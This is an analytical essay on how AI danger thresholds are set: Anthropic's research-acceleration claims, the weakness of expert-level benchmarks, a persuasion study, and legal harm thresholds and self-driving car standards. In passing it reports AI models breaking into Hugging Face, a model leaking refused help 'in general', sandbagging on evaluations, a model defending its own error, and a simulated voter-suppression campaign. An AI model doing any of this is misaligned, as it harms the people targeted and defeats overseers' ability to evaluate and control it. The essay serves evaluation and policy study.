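The choice of trend is also a problem. The threshold refers to progress in 2018–2024, but Anthropic compares new models with a line fitted to the models that came before Mythos Preview. If progress along that line was already 1.5 times as fast as in 2018–2024, it would need to speed up by only another third to reach double the 2018–2024 rate.

Anthropic reports that its other internal measures of how much AI speeds up its research don't show a sustained doubling due to AI. It removed many of these measures from the public version of its August 2026 risk report because they are sensitive, so nobody outside the company can check this claim from published evidence. Anthropic also warns that its indicators lag, so it would have difficulty measuring a very recent acceleration.

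METR provided the main external assessment. It had ten working days with Mythos 5.1 and ran three tests, but relied mostly on information from Anthropic, including scores on 212 benchmarks, answers to a questionnaire and an interview with a researcher. The model did much better than Claude Fable 5 and Opus 5 at training a small language model quickly, though METR thinks Anthropic may have trained its models for similar tasks. It performed below expert level on open-ended research and on judging conceptual arguments.

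METR concluded that the model is probably unable to "fully and reliably" automate frontier research projects lasting several weeks, but is likely to speed researchers up noticeably. It argues that real research gives slower and more expensive feedback than most tests do, and therefore depends more on judgment. This conclusion supports Anthropic's view that the model can't replace its researchers. It gives weaker support to Anthropic's view on the pace of progress, because METR didn't try to estimate how much the model speeds up research and wasn't checking compliance with any threshold.

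### What it means for Claude to "lead" 26% of the work

In a September 2026 post on measuring the pace of AI development, Anthropic estimated that Claude "led" 26% of the company's AI research and development work in August, up from less than 1% in February. Claude did this work under human supervision. Anthropic used its own models to make the ratings behind the estimate.

It doesn't show whether Claude can replace Anthropic's researchers. To replace them, a model would have to be able to do all of their work, and people led or shared the other 74%. That work may also be the hardest to hand over, particularly if it includes deciding which research is worth doing.

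The 26% figure also doesn't show whether progress has doubled. If Claude did 26% of the work instantly and people did the rest at their old speed, the work would take 74% as long, and progress would be 1.35 times as fast. If Claude also helped people do their share twice as fast, progress would be 2.7 times as fast. But if most of what Claude led was extra work that nobody would otherwise have done, the pace of progress might hardly change.

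The growth from under 1% to 26% in six months is more informative than the share itself. If the ratings are consistent, Anthropic is handing its research over to AI quickly, and a judgment made in August could soon be out of date.

### A threshold met in advance

Anthropic changed its conclusion in November. In the system card for Claude Mythos 5.2, dated 9 November, it judged that the model did not meet the threshold for doubling the pace of progress, "though this assessment is uncertain". The next day, in an amendment to the prospectus for its planned share sale, it announced that it had met the threshold. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) quotes the amendment, in which Anthropic based this conclusion on its overall rate of progress and on what it expects from future models, "rather than on what we have observed from current models".

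Zinner points out that both statements can be true, since one is about a single model and the other is about where the company's research is going. A threshold for the pace of progress doesn't really apply to a single model, because several models may contribute to an acceleration, including some that the company never releases. Anthropic's August report covered two models that the company has no plans to make public.

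There is a good case for acting on a forecast, because if Anthropic waited for a full year of doubled progress, it would already have made two years' worth at the old rate. However, nothing in the determination shows that progress has doubled, and outsiders know even less about Anthropic's future models than about its redacted measurements. The company's motives are also mixed. A prospectus has to warn investors about risks, which favours declaring the threshold met early, but rapid progress also attracts investors.

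Techkoll's *Anthropic har aktiverat en del av sitt säkerhetsramverk inför börsintroduktionen* (2026), citing the *Financial Times*, reports that Anthropic has activated part of its safety policy. At the end of November, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company had postponed the first stage of training its next frontier model from November to January to meet higher safety and security standards. Mathur's *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* reports that Amodei also called for legal limits on AI systems that develop more capable AI, and for giving independent evaluators access similar to that of employees. Such evaluators could examine measurements Anthropic withholds from the public and check whether its forecasts of faster progress come true.

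## What does a threshold mean once models outperform human experts?

For several years, developers could defend releasing a model by showing that it did badly on dangerous tasks. In Transformer's *The way we evaluate AI model safety might be about to break*, Lawrence Chan of METR describes companies as implicitly relying on low benchmark scores to justify safety. A model that failed a biology test was unlikely to help anyone build a weapon. Models now beat experts on many of these tests, and a high score is much harder to interpret than a low one.

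Suppose a novice must complete three steps to make a biological weapon: solve the problems that come up in the laboratory (a 5% chance), carry out the techniques by hand (10%), and obtain the materials without alerting anyone (10%). The chance of completing all three is 0.05%. If a model is no better than the novice at solving laboratory problems, its advice doesn't change that figure, and an evaluator can conclude this without knowing anything about the other two steps. If the model raises the first chance to 90%, the total rises 18-fold to 0.9%. But even perfect advice on the first step couldn't raise the total above 1%, and if novices could never master the techniques, the total would be zero. The evaluator therefore needs to know about all three steps to judge how dangerous the model is.

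A post on the blog Planned Obsolescence describes a "weird one-directionality" in which a model that fails a test is probably safe, but one that passes may or may not be dangerous. Ho and Berg see biology benchmarks the same way, considering a poor score a good sign and a high score "highly ambiguous".

*Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners* (2026), from the Washington think tank CSIS, compares a harmful outcome to a gate and an attacker's resources to a ladder. A model can add rungs such as information, code and plans, but whether the attacker reaches the gate depends on which rungs are still missing. For example, a model that explains how to enrich uranium doesn't supply centrifuges, so it brings an ordinary person no closer to a bomb, but it could help a state that already has centrifuges.

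### What a low score has to assume

A low score rules out a danger only if the test drew out the model's full ability. The post on Planned Obsolescence describes a test by the research organisation FutureHouse in which models did far worse than PhD-level researchers at correcting laboratory protocols, but only the researchers could use tools. The post also describes how Google's Project Zero, a team of security researchers, used a newer model with better tools to raise the score on tests of one kind of software flaw from 2% to 71%, an increase that the earlier score gave little warning of.

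Attackers may also elicit more capability from a model than evaluators do. *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (2024) expects evaluators to outperform amateurs with few resources, but perhaps not states with their own specialists. A low score is therefore better evidence of what novices could do with the model than of what a state programme could do. *Model evals for dangerous capabilities*, a forum post, recommends setting the test threshold below the dangerous level of capability to leave a safety buffer.

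A model can also score badly because it refuses to answer or deliberately underperforms. Anthropic reports that its monitoring found no deliberate underperformance by Claude Mythos 5.1. But refusals are common, and an evaluator who counts them as wrong answers will underestimate what someone who bypasses them could do with the model.

The other assumption is that the harm requires the skill. The first chess programs to beat grandmasters probably had worse judgment about positions, but compensated by examining far more moves. Anyone relying on a test of that judgment would have wrongly concluded that the programs couldn't beat grandmasters. An attacker may also already have the skill that the model lacks. For example, a virologist could still get help with secrecy and logistics from a model that is bad at virology.

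### GPT-5.5 against every expert

SecureBio tested two early versions of OpenAI's GPT-5.5 in April 2026, with OpenAI's filters for biological content switched off. On four written tests, the later version outscored essentially every expert who had taken them.

| Written test | What it covers | GPT-5.5's score |
|---|---|---|
| Virology Capabilities Test | Troubleshooting virology experiments | 52.0% |
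| Molecular Biology Capabilities Test | Methods that any molecular biology laboratory needs | 56.2% |
| Human Pathogen Capabilities Test | Work on viruses that experts consider prone to misuse | 64.7% |
| World Class Bio | Rare knowledge held by a handful of experts | 53.2% |

The one exception was an expert who answered only two questions on World Class Bio. Experts often took only part of a test, so luck can affect their scores considerably. Someone with a 25% chance of answering each question correctly has a 1 in 16 chance of getting two out of two.

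Once a model reaches the 100th percentile, comparing it with humans can't measure any further progress. Earlier OpenAI models had already reached that percentile on three of the four tests. On World Class Bio, GPT-5.2 Pro had scored 63.2% on the questions it didn't refuse, ten points above GPT-5.5, but their percentiles would make them look equally good. The percentage scores show this difference, and also that GPT-5.5 missed more than a third of the marks on every test.

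The results were less conclusive when the model had to carry out tasks as an agent. On *ABC-Bench*, which includes designing DNA fragments and programming a laboratory robot, it beat the median expert but not the best existing models. It sometimes made simple errors, such as submitting a program with the wrong indentation. SecureBio's other agent test, ABLE, has nine tasks from a protein design project that could be used for good or harm. The model refused so often that SecureBio could draw few conclusions, but some of the refusals contained much of the answer. In one task the model declined to recommend a design tool for a dangerous purpose, then listed several suitable tools "in general".

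Three biologists also spent about 22 hours in conversation with the two versions. When one of them described a set of samples and a research aim, the model proposed experiments that largely matched a study that had not yet been published. It also misread a paper and defended its mistake until the biologist pointed it out. SecureBio thought the model's caution about practical details would probably make it less helpful to novices, but was more worried about experienced people, who could use high-level advice to plan their work. A comparison with experts' test scores can't show how much the model would help people who are already experts.

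### Testing beyond the human ceiling

Evaluators usually respond to a passed test by writing a harder one. The British AI Safety Institute (now the AI Security Institute) did this with biology questions that people couldn't answer by searching the web. Models matched PhD students who had an hour per question and full internet access. World Class Bio goes further, but if only a handful of people know the answers, few can write the questions, check them or provide a baseline.

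Evaluators can also make the task longer. In an extended version of its RNA design test, Anthropic gives a model up to 24 hours of tool use and eight reports on earlier attempts, with their scores. Mythos 5.1 used these reports to improve on every measure. But nobody has given people the same reports, so Anthropic warns against comparing scores from this version with the human scores.

For another biological task, Anthropic did not compare the model with humans. The model had to predict which of 1,000 altered virus shells, of a harmless type used in gene therapy, would assemble correctly. Anthropic set the mark at the score from a simple application of ESM-2, a program trained on protein sequences. Mythos 5.1 beat that score without using any such program. The comparison is useful for judging what the model adds, because anyone can already download ESM-2.

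Comparing a model with earlier models takes fewer resources, but it works badly when the models perform similarly. On Anthropic's updated version of the Virology Capabilities Test, Claude Mythos 5 scored 0.59 and Claude Opus 5 scored 0.55. On the older version, Mythos 5 scored 0.56 and Opus 5 scored 0.59. Anthropic doesn't consider these differences meaningful, so the test can no longer distinguish the two models' knowledge of virology.

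Trials of people working with a model cover more of the steps to a harm than written tests do, but they can still omit the most important ones. In one study that CSIS describes, non-experts with a model had 4.7 times the odds of writing a feasible protocol for recovering a virus, compared with people with only the internet. Producing a virus takes much more than writing a protocol, and the laboratory trial of 153 novices found no significant effect.

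The post on Planned Obsolescence proposes working backwards from a trial that would convince sceptics. Non-experts would try to make a relatively harmless virus from start to finish, half of them with an AI mentor and half with only the internet. Each would have $50,000, perhaps three months, and a secure laboratory equipped like a garage lab. They would have to find the protocol, buy the equipment, get past suppliers' checks and learn the techniques themselves. The post acknowledges that people might still disagree about whether a 5% success rate would be alarming enough or it would take 50%. But they could settle that before the trial, when nobody knows which threshold the results would meet.

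### Persuasion: the human comparison as the result

An experiment that tests whether a model changes people's minds measures persuasion directly, with no laboratory step between the test and the effect, at least for those people on that day. Comparing the model with skilled human persuaders therefore directly tests whether it can do something that campaigns and fraudsters currently need such people for.

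*AI systems out-persuade expert humans* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) made this comparison in four preregistered experiments, in which AI systems and humans tried to persuade 6,923 people. In the first three, participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it by text for about 14 minutes with a randomly assigned AI system or person, and rated it again. They were not told which they were talking to. A control group chatted with an AI about something non-political. The table gives the shift in opinion relative to that group.

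| Human persuaders | Number | Their effect | AI's lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Online workers, representative of the UK | 132 | 4.7 points | 8.2 points |
| Top tenth of a persuasion tournament | 87 | 7.2 points | 5.6 points |
| Elite debaters | 56 | 8.3 points | 4.6 points |
| The same debaters after coaching (43 returned) | 43 | 9.7 points | 4.1 points |
| Professional canvassers | 19 | 6.9 points | 5.9 points |

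This is an unusually strong human baseline. The debaters had all reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition, and four were world champions. They chose the topics, had about eight hours of paid preparation, and earned more when they did well against the AI, with a top prize of £1,000. Their coaching let them practise against the AI and see what it would have written at any point in their own past conversations. Coaching may have helped a little, but the improvement of about one point was not statistically significant. In the first two experiments, no individual persuader's estimate exceeded the AI average.

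The AI's lead came from how fast it wrote. The debaters averaged 54 words per message and took about 95 seconds over each, while the AI wrote 294 words almost instantly. When Hackenburg and colleagues held the AI to roughly human length and speed, it tied with the coached debaters, and its checkable claims per conversation fell from about 37 to 12. Across groups, the total number of claims predicted persuasion better than the number of accurate claims did, and participants mostly couldn't tell which claims were false.

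The fourth experiment measured behaviour. Participants had a £1 bonus and could give any part of it to Save the Children after talking to an AI or to one of 18 canvassers, whose firm had raised more than £800,000 for the charity. Compared with the control group, the canvassers increased donations by about 7 pence per person and the AI by about 21 pence.

Most of these effects didn't last. In September 2026 the researchers contacted participants again. Among those from the first three experiments who replied, 5 to 10 months after their conversations, the AI's effect had dropped from 12.9 points to 1.9. The human persuaders' effect had dropped from 7.3 points to 0.4 and was no longer detectable. Neither the AI nor the canvassers had a detectable effect on a new decision about donating. These models would cross a threshold that required them to out-persuade elite debaters, though not if they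 had to write at human speed. They would not cross one that required a shift of five points after six months.

The experiments probably favored the AI somewhat. The software blocked copying and pasting, though real campaigners can paste in prepared answers, and the human persuaders couldn't type while waiting for a reply. The persuaders were also strangers to the people they talked to and couldn't be seen or heard. In real life, the AI would have to find people willing to talk to it for 14 minutes without being paid. These limits matter for estimating harm, but the AI's lead over such a well-prepared group is too large and consistent to dismiss.

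### An influence campaign without real people

Anthropic tests whether a model can run a deceptive influence campaign. Under its Frontier Compliance Framework, a model reaches Tier 1 if it can automate more than half of the infrastructure steps in a campaign that would normally need several sophisticated actors. It reaches Tier 2 if it can run the whole operation with less than 10% human oversight. For Tier 2, it must also be able to build relationships, exploit trust and change a target's beliefs over the long term without the target noticing.

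In the test, a version of the model without most of its safety training runs a several-week campaign on simulated social media. In one scenario it tries to discourage a candidate's supporters from voting, and in the other it tries to inflame divisions between social groups. The simulation bans accounts and limits posting, so the model has to adapt. Mythos 5.1 scored 29.5 and 28.5 out of 32 on the hardest versions, compared with previous bests of 24 and 26 among the other models Anthropic lists. Its scores fell in the range that Anthropic associates with Tier 2, but Anthropic called the result inconclusive.

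Anthropic's first reason for doubt is that the model scored near the maximum, so the test no longer clearly distinguishes levels of ability near the threshold. This reason is weak on its own. A test that is too easy to measure how far a model exceeds the cutoff score can still show that the model reached it, and if the cutoff is in the right place, reaching it should still count. The objection works only if Anthropic now thinks the cutoff was too low.

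The second reason is much better. Other copies of Claude played the targets, and a simulated user who seems to trust the model is poor evidence that a person would. Tier 2 depends on lasting changes in people's beliefs, which can only be measured in people. Hackenburg and colleagues provide some evidence from real people. They found that several models, including the older Claude Opus 4.6, could change participants' opinions, but each conversation was short and the effects mostly faded. The experiments don't show that a model can win somebody's trust over several weeks and exploit it.

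"Inconclusive" is therefore a fair description, but it doesn't mean "not crossed". For biological weapons, Anthropic treated models as having crossed its lower threshold when it couldn't be sure whether they had. For influence campaigns, it is strengthening its safeguards while it develops a more realistic test. The fully trained models refused both scenarios.

### Is "human-level" the wrong mark?

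If a test against experts can't show whether a model is dangerous, "human-level" ability may be the wrong threshold. A harm requires particular abilities, and there is no reason why the required level should be the human one, although people often assume that AI becomes dangerous when it matches humans.

Some harms don't require expert ability. A program that writes clumsy scam messages can make money if it sends millions of them, even though any competent fraudster would write better ones. Other harms require more than almost any individual can do. For example, matching a typical security researcher would not be enough to find unknown flaws in many well-defended systems without help.

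Some abilities have no obvious human level. CSIS describes researchers who used AI models to generate thousands of candidate genomes for viruses that infect bacteria, made nearly 300 of them in a laboratory, and found that 16 worked. Biologists don't write whole genomes by hand, so a comparison with the average biologist would be meaningless. The work also took expert researchers, specially adapted models and extensive laboratory screening, so a novice with the same models would have failed, though they might help a well-equipped laboratory a lot.

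Models also improve unevenly. By the time a model matches people at the last of ten skills, it will probably be far ahead of them at several others. If a harm depends on only three of the ten, a policy triggered by general "human-level" ability could take effect years late. It could also take effect too early, if the model has matched people at everything except the one skill an attacker needs.

CSIS proposes to define danger by what changes for the attacker. A capability is dangerous when it "materially weakens a constraint" on a credible route to harm, and significantly dangerous when it lets more people cause the harm or makes the harm much faster, larger, more reliable or easier to conceal. A model could meet this definition without outperforming any human, for example by making an existing attack cheap enough to repeat a thousand times.

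### Speed, cost and copies

Tests usually compare how well a model and a person do on a single attempt, but attackers also care about how much each attempt costs. Suppose a human specialist breaks into a company account in 10% of attempts, and each attempt costs $1,000 in labor. One model has the same success rate at $5 per attempt, and a weaker model succeeds 2% of the time, also at $5 per attempt.

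| Attacker | Success rate | Cost per attempt | Cost per success | Expected successes for $10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human specialist | 10% | $1,000 | $10,000 | 1 |
| Equally skilled model | 10% | $5 | $50 | 200 |
| Weaker model | 2% | $5 | $250 | 40 |

For the same money, the weaker model breaks into 40 times as many accounts as the specialist. An evaluator who looked only at success rates would miss this, and would report that the first model had reached human level and that the weaker one was far below it. The weaker model could also finish sooner. If the specialist needs a day per attempt, ten attempts take ten days, while a hundred copies of the weaker model, each taking an hour per attempt, would make 2,000 attempts in 20 hours.

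The advantage depends on being able to fail repeatedly with little loss. If each attempt also used up $5,000 of laboratory materials, a success would cost the specialist $60,000, the equally skilled model about $50,000 and the weaker model about $250,000. A model's low running cost would then hardly help, and lower skill would be a serious handicap. The same is true if the first failure alerts the defenders. Low cost and the ability to run many copies therefore matter most for fraud, persuasion and some cyberattacks, and least for biological weapons, where each attempt takes materials and laboratory time.

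The median canvasser in Hackenburg and colleagues' persuasion study had held about 10,000 conversations in their career, and a company with enough computing power could have a model hold that many at once. Even a model only as persuasive as these canvassers would greatly increase how much persuasion someone could buy. Speed also helps defenders. After OpenAI's models broke into the AI company Hugging Face in July 2026, Hugging Face reported using AI to reconstruct more than 17,000 logged events in hours instead of days.

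A threshold can include cost explicitly, as Anthropic's threshold for replacing its own researchers does. A threshold for cyberattacks could set a limit on the cost per successful attack, though evaluators would have to keep updating it as computing gets cheaper.

### Why keep comparing models with people?

Comparisons with people are still the easiest results for policymakers to understand. Few ministers would know how to interpret a score of 52% on the Virology Capabilities Test, but they can see why it matters that a model outscored all the virologists who took it. Restrictions on AI burden companies and their customers, so governments need reasons that people outside the field can follow. A list of ten ability levels, each with its own units, would be more precise but much harder to defend in public.

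A reader who hears "better than virologists" may wrongly conclude that the model can do a virologist's job, or that anyone with access to it can. CSIS recommends that evaluators instead test what novices, experts, organisations and states can each accomplish with and without a model. A minister could understand those results just as easily, and they would also show whose abilities had changed, which comparing the model with an expert does not.

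## How much harm is too much, and compared with what?

Legislators can write a law about dangerous AI by naming an amount of harm, without having to interpret test scores. Three American states now use the same two figures: harm to more than 50 people, or more than $1 billion in damage. OpenAI uses much larger figures to decide which risks its main safety policy covers.

California's Senate Bill 53, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), defines "catastrophic risk" as a "foreseeable and material risk" that an advanced model will materially contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident. New York's RAISE Act, as amended by a bill that the New York State Senate has published, uses the same figures and adds that a fall in share values doesn't count as property damage. The engrossed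 text of the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315) also uses these figures. The governor signed that act on 6 July 2026, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*.

| | People killed or seriously injured | Damage | Wording on likelihood |
|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | More than 50 | More than $1 billion, property | "Foreseeable and material" |
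| New York, original RAISE Act | 100 or more | At least $1 billion | "Probable consequence" |
| New York, amended RAISE Act | More than 50 | More than $1 billion, property | "Foreseeable and material" |
| Illinois, SB 315 | More than 50 | More than $1 billion, property | "Foreseeable and material" |
| OpenAI, "severe harm" | Thousands | Hundreds of billions of dollars, economic | "Plausible" |

An attack that killed 60 people and destroyed $300 million of property would exceed the harm figures in all three current laws, but not those in the original RAISE Act or OpenAI's definition. A cyberattack that killed nobody and destroyed $5 billion of property would exceed every state's figure but be far below OpenAI's.

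OpenAI says it set a high bar so that the most severe risks get attention in proportion to their size, and that its other safety work covers smaller harms. In the governance framework it wrote to comply with the new laws, OpenAI includes risks of more than 50 deaths or $1 billion of property damage, and warns that the *Preparedness Framework* may define catastrophic risk differently. OpenAI therefore uses two harm thresholds, and the higher is at least 20 times the lower in deaths and 100 times in money.

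### What the legal figures leave out

The figures are political choices, and they changed while legislators were writing the bills. An earlier draft of SB 53 required more than 100 deaths or serious injuries, according to an analysis by the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection. New York's original figure was also 100, according to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025). Both states halved the number of people but kept the $1 billion damage figure, which doubled the damage treated as equivalent to one casualty from $10 million to $20 million. OpenAI's figures imply roughly $100 million per casualty.

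SB 53 also requires the harm to come from a model doing one of three things: giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; committing a cyberattack or a serious crime without meaningful human oversight; or escaping the control of its developer or user. The Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* lists the casualty figure and these three kinds of conduct as if any one were enough, but the statute requires both the harm and the conduct. The definition would exclude thousands of deaths, one at a time, from a chatbot's bad medical advice, as well as a series of ten attacks that each killed 45 people.

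The phrase "expert-level" adds a human comparison to a law that otherwise relies on fixed amounts. A model's help could contribute to 60 deaths and still not meet the weapons condition, if it falls short of what an expert would give. The law also excludes information that is publicly accessible in a similar form from "a source other than a foundation model". This is in effect a pre-AI baseline, because a developer can cite a textbook, but not a rival's chatbot, to show that its model added nothing.

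In their 2025 recommendations from the University of California, Berkeley, Raman and colleagues define intolerable risks much more broadly, as risks of severe harm to public safety or human rights, of inequality or economic loss, or of an "unwelcome alteration of values and societal norms". Their definition covers chains of events and accumulating failures as well as single disasters. It would include large-scale discrimination, which SB 53 does not cover. But there is no unit for measuring an unwelcome change in values, so it is harder to say when such a risk has become intolerable. A death count omits a great deal of harm, but people can usually agree on it.

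The 50-person laws use the figure mainly to define which risks a large developer must assess and describe in public. They don't forbid anyone to exceed it. The threshold for reporting actual incidents is far lower, because a loss of control that injures one person counts. Developers have 15 days to report such an incident in California and 72 hours in New York and Illinois.

Even that threshold can exclude incidents that serve as warnings. OpenAI revised its safety practices partly because its models broke into Hugging Face, according to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training*, but the break-in caused no known deaths or injuries. Under the three laws, an incident without deaths or injuries counts only if a catastrophic risk leads to more than $1 billion of property damage, or if a model deceives its developer to get round its controls.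 Only the deception category requires no harm, and it excludes behaviour that a test was designed to provoke.

Inflation also lowers the real value of a fixed dollar threshold. At 3% a year, $1 billion loses half its value in about 24 years, so the same law would gradually come to cover smaller disasters. SB 53 requires California's Department of Technology to review some definitions every year, including those that determine which models and companies the law covers, but "catastrophic risk" is not one of them.

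### "Material" is not a number

The laws define severity precisely but leave likelihood vague. Suppose one model has a 1 in 100 chance per year of contributing to 60 deaths, and another has a 1 in 10 million chance. Most people would call the first risk material and the second negligible, but SB 53 sets no threshold between them. New York's original wording, "probable consequence", required a higher likelihood. A 1% chance of 1,000 deaths could well be a material risk even though the deaths are improbable.

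OpenAI's definition of severe harm doesn't mention likelihood. To decide which kinds of capability to track, OpenAI asks whether a severe harm is "plausible", meaning that it can identify a causal path from the model to the harm. This is a sensible way to list dangers, but it doesn't separate a path that somebody might follow next year from one that nobody is likely to follow in a century.

Older safety rules often give numbers for both the harm and its likelihood. In *Reducing Risks, Protecting People* (2001), Britain's Health and Safety Executive proposed treating the risk of an accident that kills 50 or more people at a major industrial site as intolerable if its estimated frequency exceeds 1 in 5,000 per year. An engineer can, at least in principle, check a plant against that limit. California's SB 53 uses almost the same number of deaths but leaves developers to decide for themselves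 what "material" means.

One defence of the vaguer wording is that probabilities for AI would be mostly guesswork, whereas chemical plants have decades of records on valves and pumps. Raman and colleagues note that estimates for rare or novel catastrophes depend on debatable assumptions and may give a very broad range instead of a clear line. But they also point out that a capability threshold can contain an implicit tolerance for risk. A company that acts only when its model can triple a novice's chance of success has accepted the risk from any smaller increase, whether or not it has estimated how many deaths this might mean.

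### From a tolerable risk to a capability threshold

Koessler and colleagues want the tolerance to come first, and would derive the capability threshold from it.

Suppose a regulator decides that the yearly chance of a biological attack killing 1,000 people must not exceed 1 in 10,000. Analysts believe five groups a year attempt such an attack, each with a 1 in 100,000 chance of succeeding without AI. The present risk is therefore about 1 in 20,000, half the limit. If a model doubled each group's chance, the total would reach the limit, so the capability threshold would be "doubles a group's chance of success". Evaluators can look for a doubling in a trial, although they can't observe the attacks.

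The result depends heavily on how many groups there are, which nobody knows.

| Groups attempting an attack each year | Risk without AI | Increase the limit allows |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 in 100,000 | Tenfold |
| 5 | 1 in 20,000 | Twofold |
| 10 | 1 in 10,000 | None |
| 50 | 1 in 2,000 | Already over the limit |

Raman and colleagues describe this difficulty and recommend a margin of safety to allow for it. But in this case, a cautious regulator who planned for ten groups instead of five would have to forbid any increase. Raman and colleagues also suggest supplementing the estimates with qualitative judgments and involving people outside the companies in deciding what is tolerable. They would rather have "good, not perfect" thresholds now than wait for better data.

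I think the calculation is still worth doing, because it makes the most important assumption explicit. Without it, two experts who disagree about whether a threefold uplift is acceptable would argue over the word "significant", when they may actually disagree about the number of groups. Intelligence agencies can at least gather evidence on that number.

In standard risk management, according to Ziosi and colleagues, an organisation sets its criteria for acceptable risk during planning, before it analyses any particular risk. A developer that sets a threshold for the severity of harm but not for its likelihood has only partly defined those criteria.

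### Why expected deaths can mislead

A simple way to combine a harm's likelihood and severity is to multiply them. A yearly chance of 1 in 10,000 that 1,000 people die comes to 0.1 expected deaths a year. This lets us compare very different dangers, but it also makes some of them look the same when they aren't.

| Yearly chance | Deaths if it happens | Expected deaths per year |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10 | 1 | 0.1 |
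| 1 in 10,000 | 1,000 | 0.1 |
| 1 in 10 million | 1 million | 0.1 |

A reasonable argument for treating these rows alike is that each victim loses as much whether they die alone or with a thousand others, and that a government that spends more on preventing deaths in large disasters has less to spend on preventing ordinary ones. But large disasters do extra damage. A thousand casualties in a day can overwhelm a city's hospitals, so people die who would have survived a smaller accident. A million deaths could bring down institutions that survivors rely on.

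Rare disasters are also much harder to learn from. If a machine kills one person every ten years on average, its operator will notice within a few decades and can check whether a repair has helped. But if the chance of a disaster is 1 in 10,000 a year, there is a 99.7% chance of seeing none in 30 years. At 1 in 1,000 a year, the chance of seeing none is still 97%, so 30 years without a disaster would barely help anyone tell the two risks apart.

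An expected value doesn't show how uncertain the underlying probability is. Suppose analysts are 90% confident that the yearly chance of an event that would kill 1,000 people is 1 in 10,000, but think there is a 10% chance that they have misunderstood the danger and the true figure is 1 in 100. The expected deaths rise from 0.1 to about 1.1 a year, and more than nine-tenths of that total comes from the 1 in 100 case. Refining the original estimate would hardly change the total, so the analysts would do better to look for what they might have missed.

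Some regulators therefore require the chance of an accident to fall faster than its death toll rises. A guideline long used in the Netherlands for hazardous plants allowed an accident killing 10 people at a rate of 1 in 100,000 per year, but one killing 100 people only at 1 in 10 million. If each tenfold increase in deaths requires a chance 100 times lower, the limit for 1,000 deaths is 1 in a billion, and the risk in the worked example is 100,000 times too high. That risk would still pass the British line, which covers all accidents with 50 or more deaths and doesn't become stricter for larger ones. Two governments with long experience of industrial safety would therefore disagree about whether the same 0.1 expected deaths are acceptable.

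### Two standards for self-driving cars

A limit is easier to choose for self-driving cars because people already drive and governments count how many of them die driving. Britain has chosen to compare the cars with human drivers, while the European Union suggests a fixed rate.

Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 requires the government to draw up safety principles with two aims. The first is a standard for the driving, that authorised vehicles should be at least as safe as "careful and competent human drivers". The second is that roads overall should be safer with these vehicles than without them.

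A careful and competent driver is safer than the average one, because the average includes people who are drunk, exhausted or looking at their phones. Before the Act, the Law Commissions consulted on this standard and two alternatives: a car safer than the average driver, and one as safe as a driver who never causes an accident through their own fault. British courts already use the competent and careful driver standard to judge whether somebody drove dangerously, but they apply it to what one person did on one occasion. Road statistics don't include a death rate for careful drivers.

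Someone has to estimate that rate. For example, suppose that all drivers together cause 3 deaths per billion kilometres, and that half the deaths involve drunk, speeding or distracted drivers, who account for a tenth of the distance. The other drivers cause 1.5 deaths over 0.9 billion kilometres, or about 1.7 per billion. The standard would then be almost twice as strict as one set at the average for all drivers.

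The EU's figure is in a footnote to Implementing Regulation 2022/1426, its rules for approving fully automated vehicles. The footnote gives 10⁻⁷ deaths per hour of operation, or one death in 10 million hours, as a rate that could be considered acceptable for bringing such a vehicle to market. The figure is only indicative, and manufacturers may use other measures if they can show that the risk is reasonable. It is based on accident data for human-driven cars, lorries, buses and coaches, so it is another fixed level derived from human performance.

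Converting the limit of one death per 10 million hours into deaths per kilometre, for comparison with ordinary road statistics, requires assuming an average speed. At 50 km/h, 10 million hours is 500 million kilometres, so the limit is equivalent to 2 deaths per billion kilometres. At 30 km/h it is equivalent to 3.3, and at 100 km/h to 1. A robotaxi in slow traffic can therefore have more deaths per kilometre than one on a motorway and still meet the limit.

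Human drivers do somewhat worse. About 1,600 people died on Britain's roads in 2024, while vehicles covered roughly 540 billion kilometres, a rate of about 3 deaths per billion kilometres. The US road safety regulator's early estimate for 2024 was 1.20 deaths per 100 million miles, or about 7.5 per billion kilometres. These averages cover all kinds of road, while a robotaxi may use only some of them.

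The choice of standard can decide whether a car passes, as four imaginary cars show:

| Car's deaths per billion km | Average US driver (7.5) | Average British driver (3) | EU figure at 50 km/h (2) | Careful driver in the example (1.7) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | Passes | Fails | Fails | Fails |
| 2.5 | Passes | Passes | Fails | Fails |
| 1.8 | Passes | Passes | Passes | Fails |
| 1 | Passes | Passes | Passes | Passes |

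A fixed rate does not change when human drivers improve. If better brakes and less drunk driving cut Britain's death rate to 1.5 per billion kilometres, a car that caused 1.8 would make the roads more dangerous while still meeting the EU figure. Britain's standard would become stricter as people drove better, but it would also become looser if they drove worse.

### How Waymo compares with human drivers

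The largest body of evidence on driverless cars comes from Waymo, an American robotaxi company. In a peer-reviewed paper in *Traffic Injury Prevention* (2025), Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues compared the crash record of Waymo's cars over 56.7 million miles with that of human drivers. The cars drove in Phoenix, San Francisco, Los Angeles and Austin with nobody at the wheel. The researchers work for Waymo, but outsiders can check much of the data because American companies must report crashes of automated vehicles to the government.

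Kusano and colleagues based the human benchmark on police crash records and estimates of distance driven in the same areas. They left out motorways, where Waymo did not then carry the public, and weighted the human figures towards the parts of each city where Waymo drove most. They also raised the human figures for injury crashes because people don't report all of them to the police, whereas Waymo has to report even minor collisions. They counted every crash a vehicle was involved in, whoever caused it.

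| Type of crash | Reduction compared with human drivers |
|---|---|
| Injury to a pedestrian | 92% |
| Injury to a cyclist | 82% |
| Injury to a motorcyclist | 82% |
| Injury in a collision between vehicles at a junction | 96% |
| Suspected serious injury or death, all types | 85% |

The reductions are large and appear across quite different kinds of crash, so a flaw in one benchmark is unlikely to explain them all. The last row is the least certain because serious crashes are rare. Its 95% confidence interval runs from 39% to 99%.

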